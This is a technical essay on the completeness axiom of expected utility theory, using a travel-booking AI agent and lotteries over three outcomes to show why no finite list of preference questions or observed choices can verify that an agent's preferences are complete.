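# The Completeness Axiom and the Problem of Verifying It for an AI Agent's Choices over Lotteries

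## Lotteries, preferences and what the completeness axiom says

The completeness axiom is one of the assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It requires that, for any two options, an agent regards at least one as no worse than the other. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) to derive a numerical measure of utility from assumptions about preference. Economists and philosophers have argued about it ever since, mostly with people in mind. The axiom matters for artificial agents too, because anyone who describes such a system as maximising expected utility assumes that its preferences are complete. A few definitions determine what one would have to know about an AI agent to say that its preferences over lotteries are complete.

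### Lotteries over three outcomes

Suppose an agent books travel, and each request has one of three outcomes: a seat on a direct flight, a seat on a train, or no booking. The agent ranks them in that order, so we can call them Best, Middle and Worst. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. We write them in the order Best, Middle, Worst. If the agent buys a standby ticket with a 70% chance of a seat on the flight and otherwise no booking, it has chosen the lottery (0.7, 0, 0.3). A place on a waiting list with a 70% chance of the flight and the train as a fallback is (0.7, 0.3, 0). A guaranteed seat on the train is also a lottery, (0, 1, 0).

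Lotteries can describe ordinary choices as well as gambles. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the chance of rain is 80%, leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry without having to carry it, while taking it means carrying it for certain.

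Every lottery over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Best is the top corner, Worst the bottom left and Middle the bottom right, so the height of a point gives the chance of Best. The standby ticket is on the left edge, seven tenths of the way up from Worst, and the waiting-list place is on the right edge at the same height. Points in the interior are lotteries in which all three outcomes are possible. Even with only three outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, and the completeness axiom covers every pair of them.

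Two lotteries L and N also combine into a third. For a probability a, the mixture aL + (1−a)N gives the agent L with probability a and N otherwise. A fair coin toss between the standby ticket and the sure train is the lottery (0.35, 0.5, 0.15), which is the midpoint of the line between them on the drawing.

### Strict preference, indifference and gaps

The theory starts from a single relation, weak preference. L ≽ N means that the agent considers L at least as good as N. For any pair, L ≽ N may or may not hold, and N ≽ L may or may not hold, so there are four possible results.

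| L ≽ N | N ≽ L | Name |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for L |
| no | yes | strict preference for N |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Completeness is the condition that for all lotteries L and N, either L ≽ N or N ≽ L, or both. It excludes only the bottom row of the table, and a single pair in that row makes the whole relation incomplete. (Since L and N may be the same lottery, the axiom also entails that the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself.) To call the booking agent's preferences complete, one would have to know that, for every two lotteries in the triangle, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

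Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the orthodox theory treats an agent without a preference as "exactly indifferent", meaning that it ranks the two options equally. An agent with a gap does not rank them against each other at all.

Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, draw the same distinction but take strict preference as basic, on the ground that it has a clear meaning in terms of choice and weak preference does not. They define an agent as weakly preferring L to N when everything it strictly prefers to L it also strictly prefers to N. Suppose the booking agent has no strict preference between the train and a standby ticket with a 60% chance, and it strictly prefers a 65% ticket to the 60% one but not to the train. The 60%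 ticket and the train are then noncomparable in their sense, because an agent indifferent between them would strictly prefer the 65% ticket to both.

### The other three axioms and the utility theorem

*Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in its usual modern form, which assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Transitivity requires that if L ≽ N and N ≽ K, then L ≽ K. For example, if the booking agent weakly prefers a 70% standby ticket to the train, and the train to a 50% ticket, it must weakly prefer the 70% ticket to the 50% one.

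One common version of the continuity axiom requires that if the agent strictly prefers L to N and N to K, then it strictly prefers some mixture of L and K to N, and strictly prefers N to some other mixture of L and K, where each mixture gives both L and K a positive chance. For the booking agent, this means it prefers a standby ticket to the train if the chance of a seat is high enough, perhaps 99%, and prefers the train if the chance is low enough. An agent that refused every risk of ending up with no booking, even one in a billion, would violate the axiom.

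Independence requires that L ≽ N exactly when aL + (1−a)K ≽ aN + (1−a)K, for any third lottery K and any a above zero. Suppose the agent prefers the train to a standby ticket with a 50% chance of a flight, and there is also a 20% chance that the payment system fails and the traveller gets nothing whichever option the agent picked. The comparison is then between an 80% chance of the train and a 40% chance of the flight, with no booking otherwise. Independence requires the agent to still prefer the train, because the added risk is the same for both options.

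If a preference relation satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that L ≽ N exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least as high as under N. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so for the booking agent we can set u(Best) = 1 and u(Worst) = 0. Then u(Middle) is the chance of a seat at which the agent is indifferent between the standby ticket and the train. Completeness guarantees that the agent has a preference or is indifferent at every chance from 0 to 1, and the other axioms ensure that it prefers the train below a single break-even point and the ticket above it. If that point is 0.6, we can calculate every other comparison in the triangle. For instance, a coin toss between the 70% ticket and the train has an expected utility of 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, so the agent prefers it to the train.

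Now suppose the agent's preferences are incomplete. It strictly prefers the ticket when the chance of a seat is 70% or more and strictly prefers the train when the chance is 50% or less. At every chance in between, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The agent can still satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable version of continuity, but no value of u(Middle) represents its preferences. If u(Middle) is 0.6, for example, a 65% ticket has a higher expected utility than the train, although the agent does not prefer the ticket.

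Only half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem survives without the completeness axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) showed that there is still a utility function for which strict preference implies higher expected utility, but the converse no longer holds. The value 0.6 works for the booking agent in this weaker sense, and so does 0.55 or 0.65, so the function is not unique even after one fixes the zero and the unit. Many later theorists use a set of utility functions instead of a single one. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if the continuity assumption is strengthened, so the exact wording of continuity matters more without completeness.

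Independence becomes more contentious too. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* introduces a further condition that sounds hard to deny, Negative Dominance: if an agent strictly prefers lottery L to lottery N, it must strictly prefer some possible outcome of L to some possible outcome of N. Suppose an agent counts apples and oranges separately, and strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever the first has a higher expected number of each fruit. It prefers a coin toss between ten apples and ten oranges to a sure basket of three apples and three oranges, because the toss yields five of each on average. But it does not prefer ten apples alone to the basket, nor ten oranges alone. This agent satisfies Independence but violates Negative Dominance, and the paper proves that the two conditions conflict whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough domain. Someone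 who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up something else as well.

### What completeness does not require

Completeness is a weaker property than it may sound. An agent that prefers making no booking to taking the train, and the train to the flight, has complete preferences if it extends this upside-down ranking to every lottery. The agent does not need to be able to give reasons for its comparisons, or even to speak.

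Completeness does not imply transitivity either. An agent could compare lotteries only by their most probable outcomes, with a fixed rule for ties, and prefer flight to train, train to no booking, and no booking to flight. Its preferences are complete because it can compare any two lotteries, but they are cyclic and therefore not transitive.

Completeness does not require strict preferences either. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries weakly prefers each lottery to every other, so it is complete. It also satisfies the other three axioms (continuity trivially, since the condition never applies), and a utility function that gives every outcome the same number represents its preferences. An agent that has a gap between every two distinct lotteries, and weakly prefers each lottery only to itself, is incomplete, but it too satisfies transitivity, independence and the version of continuity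 above. Neither agent has any strict preferences, so an observer who knew only their strict preferences could not tell which one is complete.

Karni and Vierø's definitions do not distinguish an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries from one with preference gaps everywhere. If strict preference is basic and the agent has none, then every lottery is trivially at least as good as every other, so both agents count as indifferent. Karni and Vierø exclude this case by assuming that the agent has at least one strict preference. The assumption is harmless for an agent that books flights, but the need for it shows that whether an agent's preferences count as complete depends partly on which relation the theorist takes as basic.

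### Doubts among the theory's founders

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness only provisionally. In words that Cailloux and Destercke quote, they asked the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person who, for any two imagined events, "possesses a clear intuition of preference". Karni and Vierø open their paper with a remark from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives he prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded this as a question of fact that deserved further study, for organisations as well as individuals. In another passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, they called it "very dubious" whether the idealisation of complete preferences was appropriate or even convenient.

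They did not always keep this distinction. In a footnote on how to measure utility, they imagine a person choosing between one unit of some good for certain and a chance of two units. If the person "cannot state a preference either way", they conclude that the two options have equal utility, which follows only if completeness holds.

Aumann's objection in 1962 went further. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He wrote that all of them are inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but that completeness alone is hard to accept even as a norm of rationality. Some comparisons involve situations that a person will never face, and he may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Others are too complex for intuition. A person may also have rough preferences without sharp ones. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance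 of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but reverses the preference when the odds are swapped. Aumann saw nothing irrational in this person declining to name the exact odds at which the preference switches.

In a later example from Karni and Vierø, a patient must choose between a treatment expected to add 20 years of life at 70% quality and another expected to add 15 years at 90%. The patient may find it hard to say which is better. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) points to a more ordinary cause: a person may lack information about the options. These cases show more clearly that comparing options is hard than that the person lacks a preference. A patient who accepted the rule of multiplying years by quality would get 14 against 13.5 and prefer the first treatment. A defender of completeness can say that the patient has a preference but has not yet worked it out,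 and a critic can reply that nothing obliges the patient to adopt that rule rather than another.

The evidence against completeness also looks stronger or weaker depending on what "preference" means. Cailloux and Destercke count a person as preferring one option only if the attraction is stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes in presentation. People often fail to meet that standard. In one study they report, 104 subjects chose directly between a full clean-up of a polluted beach and a cheaper partial one, and 48% picked the full clean-up. The experimenters inferred the preferences of another 170 subjects from the cost at which they judged the two plans equal, and only 12% favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke take reversals like this as a sign that many people had no clear preference. A theorist who lets preferences vary with how the question is asked could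 instead hold that people's preferences are complete under each procedure but differ between the two.

### The case that comparison is always possible

Some defenders of the axiom consider it a minor assumption. The forum post *Don’t Get Distracted by the Boilerplate* describes completeness as "really just there to keep the math clean". It rests the case for utility functions instead on the claim that others can exploit an agent without one through a sequence of trades.

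Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) offer a more ambitious defence in *The case for comparability*, where they argue that comparison is built into the logic of words like "better". Under their principle, Comparability, if x is at least as F as itself and y is at least as F as itself, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. F can be any adjective that admits of degrees, and they extend the principle to verbs, as in "like at least as much". The opening condition excludes things to which F doesn't apply. The square root of two is not at least as tall as itself, so the principle doesn't imply that its height can be compared with the Eiffel Tower's. F must also keep one meaning throughout, so the principle doesn't imply that a seminar, which is long in time, can be compared in length with Fifth Avenue, which is long in space.

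Dorr and colleagues claim that Comparability explains why several patterns of inference seem plainly valid, and that its failure would have absurd consequences. One set of their arguments uses the distinction between things that are good and things that are not. Suppose x is good and y is not. Anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good, so y is not at least as good as x. But x might not be at least as good as y either, in which case the two are incomparable. A principle called Strong Monotonicity rules this out by stating that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Two incomparable things would then have to be either both good or both not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments that start from this principle. Someone who believes in incomparability can reject Strong Monotonicity and still accept the weaker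 claim that anything at least as good as a good thing is good.

In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues assume Comparability and draw further controversial conclusions from it. They acknowledge that opponents may treat those conclusions as additional reasons to reject Comparability. They note that linguists who study gradable adjectives widely assume the principle, while many philosophers deny it.

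Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, likewise argued that no two bearers of value are incomparable, but she did so by widening the notion of comparison. This does not support the completeness axiom because, as Dorr and colleagues read her later work, two items can be comparable even though neither is at least as good as the other, and such a pair violates the axiom.

Even if Comparability is true, it does not settle whether the booking agent's preferences are complete. One itinerary can be better than another without the agent preferring it, so the relevant comparative would have to be something like "the agent likes L at least as much as N". Comparability covers that phrase in its ordinary sense, provided the agent has likings at all, but it does not cover technical terms. Dorr and colleagues discuss logicians who use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". Many pairs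 of propositions do not entail each other in either direction, but Dorr and colleagues do not count these as counterexamples, because the logicians' phrase is not a genuine comparative. A tester who defines weak preference by what a system is disposed to choose, or by some quantity inside it, has also introduced a technical term. Whether that relation is complete is a fact about the system that cannot be derived from the logic of English comparatives.

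## What incomplete preferences look like and why no list of questions covers them

A tester who has settled what weak preference means for the booking agent still has to find out whether the agent has any preferential gaps. This is easier to think about with an exact description of an agent that has them, which exists for agents that satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. Their preferences are like those of a committee whose members all maximise expected utility. The committee counts one lottery as at least as good as another only if every member does.

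### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem behind this description. It drops completeness and keeps four assumptions about weak preference: reflexivity (the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself), transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means that if one sequence of lotteries approaches L, another approaches N, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to the corresponding one in the second, then it weakly prefers L to N.

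An agent meets these assumptions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and N,

L ≽ N if and only if E_L[u] ≥ E_N[u] for every u in U,

where E_L[u] is the expected value of u under L. This is a unanimity rule. A single function with a higher expected value for N is enough to rule out a weak preference for L. If one function has a higher value for L and another a higher value for N, there is no weak preference in either direction, so the pair is a gap. The preference is complete exactly when one function can replace the whole set, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, point out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern agent is then a committee of one.

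Theorists interpret the set in different ways. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) compares the agent to a coalition of distinct people who follow the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) mentions another interpretation, in which a single person is unsure about their future tastes. The theorem implies only that the agent's preferences are the ones the set would produce, not that the agent contains several utility functions or computes anything with them.

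The theorem also holds for more than three outcomes. Dubra and colleagues allow infinitely many, provided they form a compact metric space, as the sums of money from zero to a million do. Leonetti considers lotteries that each involve only finitely many outcomes. Under a suitable continuity condition, a set of utility functions exists for these lotteries if all the outcomes can be listed one after another, but may not exist otherwise. Outcomes that can be described in a finite text can always be listed this way (shortest descriptions first, then alphabetically), so the failures need not concern someone who tests an agent with written questions. With finitely many outcomes, a weaker continuity condition is enough. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) explain in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that this condition only concerns limits along the straight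 line between two lotteries.

### An agent that values the train at 0.51 and at 0.55

Suppose the booking agent has two utility functions, and both assign 1 to Best and 0 to Worst. They differ only on Middle, the train, which has a utility of 0.51 under one and 0.55 under the other.

A standby ticket with a chance p of a seat on the flight has an expected utility of p on both functions, because p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The train's utilities are 0.51 and 0.55. The agent weakly prefers the train if p is at most 0.51, because the train then does at least as well as the ticket on both functions. For the same reason, it weakly prefers the ticket if p is at least 0.55. When p lies strictly between 0.51 and 0.55, neither condition holds, and the train and the ticket form a preferential gap.

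The agent has a strict preference at each end of the interval. A 51% ticket ties with the train on one function and loses to it on the other, so the agent weakly prefers the train to the ticket and not the reverse. By the same reasoning, it strictly prefers a 55% ticket to the train. The agent has no break-even point because it is not indifferent at any p.

Gaps can disappear when lotteries are mixed. For example, there is a gap between any two of these three lotteries: the train, a 53% ticket, and a coin toss between the train and a 52% ticket. But the agent strictly prefers a coin toss between the train and the 53% ticket to the coin toss between the train and the 52% ticket, because the chance of the train is the same in both and the chance of the flight is half a percentage point higher in the first. So the agent can prefer a mixture of two lotteries to a third lottery even when it prefers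 neither of the two to the third.

This agent also violates the common version of the continuity axiom. It strictly prefers the 55% ticket to the train and the train to no booking, so the axiom requires it to prefer some mixture of the 55% ticket and no booking to the train. But every such mixture is a standby ticket with less than a 55% chance, and the agent prefers none of those to the train. It does, however, satisfy the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues.

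Evren traces the conflict to a theorem that the economist David Schmeidler published in 1971. If preferences are incomplete and include at least one strict preference, they cannot satisfy both of two continuity conditions. One is that weak preferences always carry over to the limit, and the other is that strict preferences always survive a small enough change in the lotteries. Evren's own theorem drops the limit condition. It requires a strictly higher expected value on every function in the set for strict preference, and a tie on every function for indifference. Under that rule, the 51% and 55% tickets would fall inside the gap. A tester who finds a strict preference right at the edge therefore learns something about which kind of continuity the agent satisfies, but the gap exists either way.

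### From one comparison to all of them

The same calculation works for any two lotteries over the three outcomes. Let g be the chance of Best under L minus the chance of Best under N, and let m be the same difference for Middle. The change in the chance of Worst doesn't matter, since Worst has the value 0. If a function gives Middle the value v, then moving from N to L changes expected utility by

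g + v × m.

There is a gap when this number is positive for one of the values 0.51 and 0.55 and negative for the other. If m is zero, the number is g on both functions and there is no gap. If m is not zero, the sign changes at v = −g/m. So L and N form a gap exactly when

0.51 < −g/m < 0.55.

The ratio −g/m is how much chance of the flight the agent would give up for each unit of extra chance of the train. If the ratio is 0.51 or less, the trade is worth making under both functions, and if it is 0.55 or more, the trade is worth making under neither.

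A coin toss between a 70% ticket and the train gives (0.35, 0.5, 0.15), and a 62% ticket gives (0.62, 0, 0.38). For this pair, g is −0.27 and m is 0.5, so the rate is 0.54 and the pair is a gap. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.605 on one function and 0.625 on the other, and the ticket's 0.62 lies between them. If the ticket is 60% instead, the rate falls to 0.5 and the agent prefers the coin toss.

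Two lines run from the Middle corner of the triangle of lotteries to the edge between Worst and Best, reaching it at heights of 0.51 and 0.55. The agent cannot rank the sure train against any lottery strictly between these lines. Through any other lottery, we can draw two lines parallel to these, and the agent cannot rank that lottery against those in the thin wedges between them.

Only differences matter because of independence. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) builds on this fact, which also explains where the set of utility functions comes from. A change from N to L is acceptable if the agent weakly prefers L to N. By independence, whether a change is acceptable depends on g and m, not on the starting lottery, and scaling the change up or down makes no difference. By transitivity, one acceptable change followed by another is acceptable. By continuity, any limit of acceptable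 changes is also acceptable. On a plot of g against m, the acceptable changes therefore fill a wedge that includes its edges. Each edge lies on a straight line through the origin, g + v × m = 0, and gives one value v for the train. For the booking agent, these values are 0.51 and 0.55. If preferences are complete, every change or its reverse is acceptable, so the wedge widens to a half-plane, whose single straight edge gives a single value for the train.

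### How much of the set is unique

More than one set of functions can represent the agent's preferences. We could add a third function that values the train at 0.53, or one for every value from 0.51 to 0.55, without changing any preference, because if one lottery's expected value is at least as high as another's at both ends of the interval, it is at least as high everywhere in between. The zero and unit of each function are also arbitrary, as they are for a single utility function. Under Dubra and colleagues' theorem, the set is unique apart from changes of these kinds (and their limits). For three outcomes, with Best fixed at 1 and Worst at 0, the preferences determine the two ends of the interval. Adding a function that valued the train at 0.56 would turn the preference for a 55.5% ticket over the train into a gap.

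Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017) shows that one can always choose the functions so that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, each function gives the preferred one a strictly higher expected value. The pair 0.51 and 0.55 lacks this property because each function has a tie at one edge of the gap. The set of all values strictly between 0.51 and 0.55 has it and represents the same preferences. Each of these values also gives a utility function in the one-directional sense that Aumann proposed in 1962, although none of them alone would reveal the gap.

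With more than three outcomes, an interval for each outcome is no longer enough to describe the agent's preferences. Suppose a morning train and an evening train are each worth 0.51 on one of the agent's functions and 0.55 on the other. If the same function gives both trains the higher value, the agent is indifferent between them. If one function gives the morning train 0.55 and the evening train 0.51, and the other reverses the values, there is a gap between the two trains. Comparing each train with standby tickets produces the same answers in both cases, so the tester has to ask about the trains together to tell the cases apart. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of outcomes.

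### Counting the questions

Suppose now that a tester wants to check completeness by asking about every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over even three outcomes, so the tester has to settle for a grid, for instance all lotteries whose probabilities are whole tenths. Choosing such a lottery means distributing ten tenths among the outcomes. With k outcomes and steps of 1/n, the number of ways to do it is

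(n + k − 1)! / (n! × (k − 1)!).

With three outcomes and probabilities in steps of one tenth, there are 66 possible lotteries, which form 2,145 distinct pairs (66 × 65 / 2). The number of pairs rises steeply with more outcomes or smaller steps.

| Lotteries in the test | Number of lotteries | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outcomes, steps of 1/10 | 66 | 2,145 |
| 3 outcomes, steps of 1/100 | 5,151 | 13,263,825 |
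| 10 outcomes, steps of 1/10 | 92,378 | about 4.27 billion |
| 500 outcomes, only even odds between two of them | 124,750 | about 7.8 billion |

At one question a second, the ten-outcome grid would take about 135 years to cover. Researchers have used lists of 500 outcomes with language models, and 50-50 lotteries between two outcomes on such a list alone give more pairs to compare than the entire grid.

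A software agent can answer many questions in parallel, so a tester might get through a few billion. But one answer per pair is seldom enough. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) models a subject who sometimes picks the option he likes less, and assumes only that he picks the preferred one more than half the time. If an agent picks its preferred option 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers is still wrong about 15% of the time. Wording matters too, as when people judged the beach clean-up differently under two procedures. Suppose the tester asks each question ten times, in both orders, in five wordings and in four settings. Each pair then takes 400 questions, which comes to 858,000 for the smallest grid in the table and about 1.7 trillion for the ten-outcome one. The numbers of wordings and settings are arbitrary, since there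 is no complete list of either.

A tester who could assume independence would need far fewer questions, and one who wanted only an estimate could sample pairs at random, but neither would check every pair.

### A full grid that misses every gap

Suppose the tester can ask about all 2,145 pairs, and for each one the booking agent reports truthfully whether it strictly prefers one lottery, is indifferent or has a gap. The agent's preferences are incomplete because it has two values for the train, 0.51 and 0.55, but the tester finds no gap.

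On this grid, g and m are whole numbers of tenths, and neither is larger than one. When two lotteries give different chances of the train, the exchange rate −g/m is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most 10. The largest such fraction not above 0.51 is 1/2, and the next one up is 5/9, or about 0.556. The exchange rate for each of these pairs is thus at most 1/2 or at least 5/9, and both utility functions rank the pair the same way. They also agree on pairs with equal chances of the train, so the agent reports a strict preference in all 2,145 cases.

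The tester would get the same answers from an agent with complete preferences that values the train at 0.53. The reports are correct, and the tested agent's preferences over these 66 lotteries are complete. The tester makes an error only when extending the result to the rest of the triangle.

Even if the other axioms hold, the tester can conclude from the grid only that the train's value lies between 1/2 and 5/9. The agent may have complete preferences and an exact value that the tester doesn't know, or incomplete preferences and no exact value. Danan and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons for working with incomplete preferences, since people may be unable to rank some options or may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the tester can't tell them apart from 2,145 truthful answers.

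A slightly finer grid, with steps of one eleventh, has 78 lotteries and 3,003 pairs, and it exposes this agent's incompleteness in only one of those pairs. The fraction 6/11, about 0.545, falls inside the interval, but it can arise only if the chance of the train changes from zero to one. The only gap is therefore between the sure train and a standby ticket with a 6/11 chance. A tester who skipped that question would again find the agent's preferences complete.

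Steps of one hundredth reveal the gap, because the grid includes the 52%, 53% and 54% tickets. But another agent might value the train at 0.501 on one function and at 0.504 on the other. The smallest fraction above 1/2 with a denominator of at most 100 is 50/99, or about 0.505, so this agent has no gap in any of the 13.3 million pairs. In general, for three outcomes, steps of 1/n always detect a gap interval wider than 1/n but can miss one of exactly that width. Going from tenths to hundredths makes the widest gap that can be missed ten times narrower and the number of pairs about 6,000 times larger.

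A gap between 0.501 and 0.504 violates the completeness axiom, which has no exception for small gaps. Such a gap may be too small to matter for many purposes, and a tester could aim for the weaker claim that the agent has no wide gaps. But the width of the interval is relative to the distance between Best and Worst. If Best were a gain of a million dollars, Worst a loss of a million, and utility proportional to money, an interval of 0.003 would correspond to a range of 6,000 dollars.

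### One gap refutes completeness, and no finite list proves it

The grids fall short because completeness is a claim about all pairs of lotteries. One established gap refutes it, however orderly the agent's other preferences are, but checking any finite number of pairs without finding a gap leaves infinitely many unchecked. No finite search can therefore disprove the claim that an agent's preferences are incomplete, although one example would prove it. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, recall Karl Popper's comparison between "all swans are white", which a single observation can refute, and "there is a non-white swan", which no number of white swans can refute.

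An axiom can be falsified only if the data can contain the kind of fact that contradicts it. If a tester can record only weak preferences, they cannot refute the claim that the agent compares every pair of lotteries, because no collection of recorded preferences shows that one is missing. If the tester can also record that a weak preference is absent, the axiom becomes refutable. It then says that there are no two lotteries L and N for which the agent lacks both L ≽ N and N ≽ L. The tester has to observe this absence, and a blank cell in their table is not enough, because it may mean either that the agent has no preference there or that nobody asked. To refute completeness, a tester therefore needs to find a pair that the agent does not compare and to have evidence that both preferences are absent.

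A finite list of questions cannot prove completeness, because some incomplete agent always gives the same answers. For any pair not on the list, one such agent matches the tested agent everywhere else but has a gap at that pair. A single isolated gap would generally violate independence, but agents like the booking agent, whose gaps violate neither independence nor transitivity, can also go undetected by any finite list of strict preferences over three outcomes. If an agent with a single value for the train gave the answers, the pairs on the list yield only finitely many exchange rates, none equal to that value, so some short interval around the value contains none of the rates. An incomplete agent with two utility functions, one valuing the train at each end of the interval, gives the same answers.

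A reported indifference would block this construction. If the agent is indifferent between the train and a 53% ticket, and the theorem's four assumptions hold, every function in the set must assign the train a value of 0.53. With only three outcomes, this leaves no pair of lotteries unranked. But the tester would be relying on independence and transitivity, which are also claims about all lotteries, so a finite list of answers cannot prove them either.

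Letting the list grow without end and studying the limit does not help either. In their paper on finite data, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert give conditions under which preferences estimated from more and more choices between two options converge to the subject's true preference. The main condition is that wherever the subject finds x at least as good as y, there are options close to x and y for which the preference is strict. But they define a preference as complete and continuous, so they assume that the subject has a complete preference and estimate which one it is.

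## Why a choice does not prove a preference

In the grid examples, the booking agent reported truthfully whether it had a strict preference, was indifferent or had a gap. Someone testing a real system usually learns much less, often only which option it chose. According to a common textbook argument, the choice alone is enough to show a preference, because an agent that acts must have preferences.

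### The argument that an agent must act

Poole and Mackworth (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, "Agents have to act, so they must have preferences." Their textbook on the foundations of computational agents adds that an agent that acts "is explicitly or implicitly preferring one outcome over the other".

1. If A and B are the only options, the agent will take one of them.
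2. If the agent takes A when it could have taken B, it weakly prefers A to B.
3. So, for any A and B, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

The first premise has to be about what the agent would do, since the agent will never face most pairs of lotteries. The premise also has to count doing nothing as an option, because if the booking agent fails to answer, the traveller ends up with no booking, which may be neither A nor B. With these qualifications, the premise is hard to deny, especially for software that produces some output for every input.

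The disputed step is the second premise. An example from the same textbook shows that this premise is false if it refers to strict preference. Twins with identical tastes are indifferent between a job with a $10,000 raise and an otherwise identical job with an extra day of vacation each month. They toss a coin to decide who takes which job, so neither twin's choice reveals a strict preference. But twins who could not compare the two jobs might also toss a coin, and then their choices would not reveal even a weak preference.

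Suppose the agent makes no mistakes and never takes an option when it strictly prefers the other one. If it takes A, the tester can conclude that it does not strictly prefer B. The agent may still strictly prefer A, be indifferent, or have a preference gap between the two. To conclude that it weakly prefers A, the tester has to exclude the gap by assuming the completeness axiom. Danan makes the same point in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, which says that choices reveal weak preferences straightforwardly if one assumes completeness, but not otherwise. Using the agent's choices to prove completeness is therefore circular, unless one defines preferring A as being disposed to take it.

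An agent can also act without a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. A traveller who likes one of five itineraries better than each of the others can book it without ranking the other four. If no itinerary stands out, the traveller can pick one by tossing a coin.

### What can produce the answer "train"

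Suppose a tester asks an agent to choose between the train and a standby ticket with a 53% chance of a seat on the flight. The tester names the train first and accepts only "train" or "ticket", so this is a forced choice. The agent answers "train". The table lists five possible causes of this answer and how the agent would answer under each if the tester changed the question.

| Cause of the answer | Same question repeated | Ticket named first | Train first, ticket raised to 90% |
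|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for the train | train | train | ticket |
| Indifference, settled by a coin toss | sometimes each | sometimes each | ticket |
| Gap, settled by a fixed rule that favours the train here | train | train | ticket |
| Position bias towards the first option | train | ticket | train |
| Noise: the agent prefers the ticket but sometimes slips | mostly ticket | mostly ticket | mostly ticket |

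A question separates two causes if they lead to different answers. Repeating the question separates a strict preference for the train, a gap with a fixed rule, and position bias, which all give the same answer each time, from a coin toss and noise, which don't. If the tester then names the ticket first, an agent with a position bias switches, while one with a strict preference or a fixed rule does not. Of the remaining pairs, a coin toss and noise are the hardest to separate, because the agent's answers vary in both cases and only the frequencies differ. The 90% ticket helps because an indifferent agent would take it every time, while a noisy one might sometimes fail to.

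None of the three questions separates a strict preference for the train from a gap that a fixed rule settles in the train's favour.

A sixth possible cause is obedience, where the agent names an option only because the tester told it to. Obedience explains why the agent answered but not why it said "train", so one of the other causes must also apply. The tester can separate obedience from the other five by dropping the instruction and seeing whether the agent still picks an option. If it doesn't, it may have a gap in its preferences, or it may be indifferent and see no reason to pick.

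An agent with a gap can also choose in other ways. If it tosses a coin, repeating the question won't distinguish it from an indifferent agent that also tosses a coin. If it takes the first option whenever it has no strict preference, it looks like an agent with a position bias until the tester raises the ticket's chance of winning to 90%. It then takes the ticket regardless of position, because it now strictly prefers it.

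Even choosing one option almost every time does not prove a strict preference for it. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time. They find it more plausible that this person strictly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. But an indifferent person who almost always breaks ties in favour of x would produce the same figure. They also discuss a third source of variation, experimentation, in which a person knows what they like best but occasionally tries something else.

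### An incomplete agent whose choices are perfectly consistent

Suppose the booking agent, whose two utility functions value the train at 0.51 and 0.55, settles every gap with a third function that values it at 0.53. The agent still has a gap when it compares a 62% ticket with a coin toss between the train and a 70% ticket. The third function gives the coin toss an expected utility of 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.615, so the agent takes the 62% ticket.

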